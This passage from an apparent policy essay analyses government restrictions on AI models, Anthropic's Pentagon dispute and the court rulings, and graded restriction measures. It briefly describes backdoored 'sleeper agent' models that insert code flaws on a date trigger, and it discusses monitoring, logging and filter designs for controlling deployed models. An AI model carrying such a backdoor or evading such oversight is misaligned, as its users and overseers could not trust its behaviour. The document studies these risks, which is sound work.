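Anthropic already knew which accounts belonged to the 111 organisations, so clause 1 needed no new technology. Lutnick issued a similar list two weeks after the shutdown and, according to Reddie, wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners". The delay probably had more to do with trust than engineering, since officials had been arguing with Anthropic over whom it had added to the earlier list.

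Clause 2 is deliberately crude because a filter can recognise a request about code much more reliably than it can tell an attacker from a defender, which requires inferring the user's purpose. If 30 million of Fable 5's 200 million users wrote code with it (both numbers are invented), they would lose it only for that work, and the other 170 million would be unaffected. For Legion, which used the model to build its platform, the effect would have been almost the same as a shutdown.

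Anthropic's policy already covered much of clauses 4 and 5, so the order would mainly have added penalties there. Clause 6 is the closest to what Lutnick wrote and the least useful, though it would at least require proof of citizenship only from people who want help with advanced security work, perhaps 500,000 instead of 50 million. A better order would drop clause 6 and verify security workers of any nationality, because citizenship predicts misuse poorly.

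To check clause 7, officials could have sent test requests from ordinary accounts on the first day while they waited for attestation. Nobody could enforce clause 8 in advance, because no layer can stop an approved American engineer from reading an answer aloud over the telephone. Prosecutors could still bring charges under the clause if they found out.

### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

A few months before the government restricted a provider's customers in June, Anthropic had been trying to restrict how the government used its models. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, since March 2025. The terms for Claude Gov were looser than the commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence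 and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department.

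On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin observed that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft.

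Hegseth's public order went far beyond the statute he cited, which covers only national-security systems. The government's lawyers later retreated. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, they told the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with their worries, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The announcement caused this over-blocking, and the lawyers' clarification won't necessarily bring those customers back.

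### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, which courts review separately, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

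The Washington court reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority of the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the definition depended on what the company does, not why. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

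On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

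According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that dislikes the model can simply not buy it, which would be a less intrusive measure. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, sees a larger problem, writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

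Thayer's point is a good reason to change supplier, but it doesn't justify a ban on all commercial dealings. Dunbar's alternative has a gap too, because the Pentagon also gets software from contractors, some of whom build Claude into it. The Pentagon could have closed that gap with a clause in the relevant contracts, without publicly calling the company a security risk.

### What Anthropic could see and stop

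Anthropic had almost no control over a Claude Gov model after delivering it. Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The two limits were therefore purely contractual. If an analyst had used Claude to build profiles of a million Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone reported it to the company.

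Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable the model in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access. Michael also said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no sign that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations, but a commander would understandably object to making that call during a battle. For exceptions to be workable, someone inside the military must be able to approve them at once and explain them afterwards.

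Anthropic kept one kind of control, over how it trains a model before delivery. According to the D.C. Circuit, restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin described one of these incidents, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts were partly considering different models, with Lin stressing what Anthropic couldn't do to one already in use and Katsas stressing what it might do to the next. The Pentagon tests each new version, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't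 reliably remove this behaviour, so the Pentagon's fear isn't technically absurd. But any AI company could do the same, as the government conceded in San Francisco, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to.

### The terms OpenAI reached

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By its published account, the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out using the system for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The weapons clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. After criticism, OpenAI added in early March that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans,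 including through data bought from commercial brokers.

OpenAI also said it would impose technical limits by supplying the models only through the cloud, running its own safety filters on them, and involving staff with security clearances. As described, this is much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In a leaked memo to his staff, which Lin's order quotes, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the customer, but it is fair to ask what the filters can detect.

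Supplying the model only through the cloud keeps it out of a drone that has lost its connection, but a connected weapon could still take instructions from it. A filter could recognise many requests to choose a target. It would do worse on surveillance, because a table of phone numbers may not show whether the owners are Americans or whether a court approved the search. The word "intentionally" could also allow analysts to collect Americans' data while looking for someone else.

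The most important unknown is whether OpenAI or the Pentagon has the final say when OpenAI's filter blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety systems. If that includes blocking lawful military requests, OpenAI has more practical power than Anthropic would have had with the veto Hegseth refused to give it. But if the Pentagon can override a block, the filter works more as a warning than as a restriction.

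The layers in earlier sections offer other arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery with a contract | Nothing | Nothing until the next version |
| Sealed weights with a 60-day lease | Whether the machine asks for a new key | The whole model, up to 60 days later |
| The provider's own filter and cleared staff | Whatever the customer lets those staff review | Single requests, if the customer accepts refusals |
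| A sealed log that an inspector reads | Only the inspector's conclusion | Nothing directly |

For a classified network, the fourth is probably the best compromise. Claude Gov's software already scored prompts. If it also wrote each score to a tamper-evident log, along with the analyst's stated legal basis for the search, a cleared inspector could check for mass surveillance and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms. Anthropic could then decline to supply the next version. The military would keep control of its operations, and its secrets would stay inside the network. The weakness is that the inspector might not be independent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

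### A ladder of six measures

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department each chose a drastic measure when milder ones were available, and Anthropic had very few measures of its own inside the classified network. A graded restriction sets out its steps before a dispute begins. It resembles the enforcement pyramid, but each step uses a particular technical layer.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Speed | Way back | Appeal |
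|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | One credible report or flag | Minutes | Withdraw the notice | Reply to the provider |
| Narrower capability | Repeated flags of one kind | Minutes with an existing filter, weeks with a new one | Restore the capability after review | Fresh check by a person within a day |
| Closer checks | An unresolved doubt about identity, ownership or use | Hours to days | Remove them once the customer passes | Another way to prove the same fact |
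| Suspension of one customer | Two independent signs, or one that an investigator confirms | Minutes | Reopen the account with its data intact | Outside reviewer within two days |
| Refusal to renew a key | A proven breach of the licence | Up to the length of the lease | Issue a new key | Before refusal, unless delay is dangerous |
| Full shutdown | A severe danger that no narrower step can stop in time | Minutes to hours | Automatic expiry, with a staged return | Court hearing within days |

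The deadlines in the last column are proposals, and no current law sets them. A provider can skip steps in an emergency, but it should have to record in the log, for the reviewer, why each lower step wouldn't work.

For Fable 5 in June, notice would have meant telling Anthropic about the jailbreak, which Amazon had already done. The next step would have been clause 2 of the redrafted order, which sends programming requests to a weaker model. Suspending one customer wouldn't have helped, because the flaw was in the filter and anyone could exploit it. A full shutdown was defensible only if rerouting programming requests would have let too much through, and nobody has published evidence on whether it would have.

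Refusing a key is slower than suspending an account but harder to reverse in practice. A hosted customer can resume work as soon as the provider reopens its account, but a customer with sealed weights may have built a secure facility around the model and may never trust the arrangement again after losing the key once. In ordinary cases, this justifies giving the customer a hearing before refusing the key.

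The statute behind the D.C. Circuit's ruling has a sensible procedure for urgent cases. The agency normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the supplier "as soon as practicable", and the supplier has 60 days to go to court. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a similar challenge after an order. The Pentagon case also shows that an official can sign a statement that no milder measure was available without having looked for one. The reviewer should therefore ask which alternatives were considered and why each was rejected.

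### What two checks add to each other

A provider can use several layers to decide which step is justified. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of banned customers. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they share one weakness, the second may miss exactly the customers who got past the first, and together they still miss 10%. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For two checks that each miss a fraction *m*, the share that both miss is

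*m² + ρ·m(1 − m)*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same customers. With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the answer is 5.5%. Half the correlation removes half the benefit of the second check.

A reseller with an office in Texas can pass checks on both its network address and its payment card, so the two are not independent evidence of where a customer is. Checks on ownership papers and traffic patterns are more independent, since someone who forges perfect papers must still make 20,000 accounts behave like unrelated people. The hardware layers share a more serious weakness. Attestation, sealed weights and signed log entries may all depend on the same chip's protection, and a key stolen with an attack like TEE.fail could defeat all three. Adding a power meter or a way for staff to report cheating would probably help more than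 adding a fourth measure inside the same chip.

Attackers also look for weaknesses that checks share. Even if two checks miss careless customers independently, their misses can become closely correlated once someone sells a kit that beats both.

Using two checks can also double the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, 200 of a provider's 10,000 accounts belonged to banned companies. Suppose each check catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and that the checks make mistakes independently.

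| Result | Banned accounts | Other accounts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag the account | 162 | 4 | Suspend it |
| One check flags it | 36 | 384 | Limit capability and check more closely |
| Neither flags it | 2 | 9,412 | Do nothing |

If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would stop 198 of the 200 banned companies' accounts but also shut out 388 innocent customers. If it acted only when both checks agreed, it would shut out just 4 innocent customers but leave 38 of the banned companies' accounts running. With a graded restriction, it can suspend the accounts that both checks flag and ask the other 420 for better evidence. Most of the 384 innocent customers among them would spend an hour finding documents instead of losing a day's work.

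False alarms aren't independent in practice either. An honest consultancy with foreign shareholders and a company VPN might fail both checks, so even the 166 suspended customers need a quick way to appeal.

### Would precise tools lead to more denial?

Critics of precise tools argue that they would make governments and companies restrict AI far more often. The June shutdown was so disruptive that more than 100 security leaders protested, an American company sued, and the government reversed itself in nineteen days. A quiet order against a few thousand people might not lead to any protest, lawsuit, or reversal.

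The cost formula from earlier gives the same prediction. If a shutdown costs bystanders $500 million, an official who counts that cost needs to expect it to prevent at least $500 million of harm. If switching off one organisation costs bystanders $10,000, the official needs to expect it to prevent only a little over $10,000 of harm, so the official will be able to justify it in far more cases.

Many small restrictions can add up to a large one. A nineteen-day shutdown of a service with 200 million users removes 3.8 billion person-days of access. A thousand orders that each block 10,000 people for a year remove 3.65 billion, and the people they block would have a hard time finding one another.

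Something like this happened with economic sanctions. The US Treasury's 2021 review of its sanctions counted 9,421 designations, up from 912 in 2000. Governments came to prefer targeted sanctions to embargoes during this period, but that can't explain the whole increase, because those years also included the September 11 attacks and disputes with Iran, Russia and North Korea.

Providers may also be reluctant to fight a quiet order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, Amodei had nevertheless resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He might have found it harder to resist a request to block a few hundred accounts, and outsiders might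 not have known about it.

Narrow rules also require more surveillance. Even a filter meant to prevent mass surveillance requires the company to inspect its customers' requests. Attribute credentials and automated scanning reduce how much any person sees, but once the software can find everyone who asks about explosives, someone can order the company to use it to find everyone who asks about a protest.

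Some evidence supports the fear of political targeting. Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, although they upheld a parallel measure. When the export order stopped Fable 5 in June, Hegseth said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, according to Rozenshtein. His reaction shows how easily officials can use a security measure in a political dispute, though it doesn't show that Lutnick acted for political reasons.

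But blunt tools didn't prevent any of this. Hegseth's order to contractors was extremely broad, and its breadth was part of the punishment. A government that wants to hurt a company can do so with a blunt tool or a precise one. Precision matters more for individuals. No government would shut down a model for 200 million people to silence one journalist, but a precise tool would let it cut off only the journalist.

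### Published rules, split control and outside review

One safeguard is to publish the rules, the reasons and the number of people each order blocks. Lutnick's June letter didn't say what the danger was. If he had been required to explain it, outside experts could have tested his reasons sooner. Publicity also helped in the Pentagon case, because Lin used Trump's and Hegseth's own posts as evidence of retaliation. But a more careful official would have written something neutral. A government can also give a reason as broad as "national security", or publish the criteria for a list while keeping the names on it secret.

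Split control requires several people to approve a restriction. The 3-of-5 arrangement for key custody already works this way, and a provider could require two signatures, one from outside the company, before it suspends a large customer. Split control works best for sealed weights, because no keyholder can use the master key alone. For a hosted model, the second signature is only a rule in the provider's software, which the provider can change. If the approvers live under the same government, it can also give them all the same order.

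Independent review can correct a wrong decision, but it is slow. Anthropic waited 17 days for Lin's temporary order, 171 for her final ruling and 200 for the Washington court's final ruling. The June shutdown ended before any court had ruled on it. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed what it called "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, and a blocked researcher would have far less financial harm to show.

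A technical review before the restriction would sometimes be faster. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a dangerous model "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. Assessors can test a jailbreak in hours, so such a review would suit a case like Amazon's report. But they would need to see secret intelligence to judge whether a company's foreign owner is a spy, and everyone else would have to trust their conclusion without seeing the evidence.

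Automatic expiry makes up for some of these delays. An official who has to justify an order again every 21 days shares some of the burden it imposes, and a forgotten restriction ends by itself. A cap on the number of orders in force at once would restrain officials more, because they would have to drop a weak case to make room for a new one. But a legislature can raise a cap, and officials can get used to renewing orders. American presidents, for example, have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.
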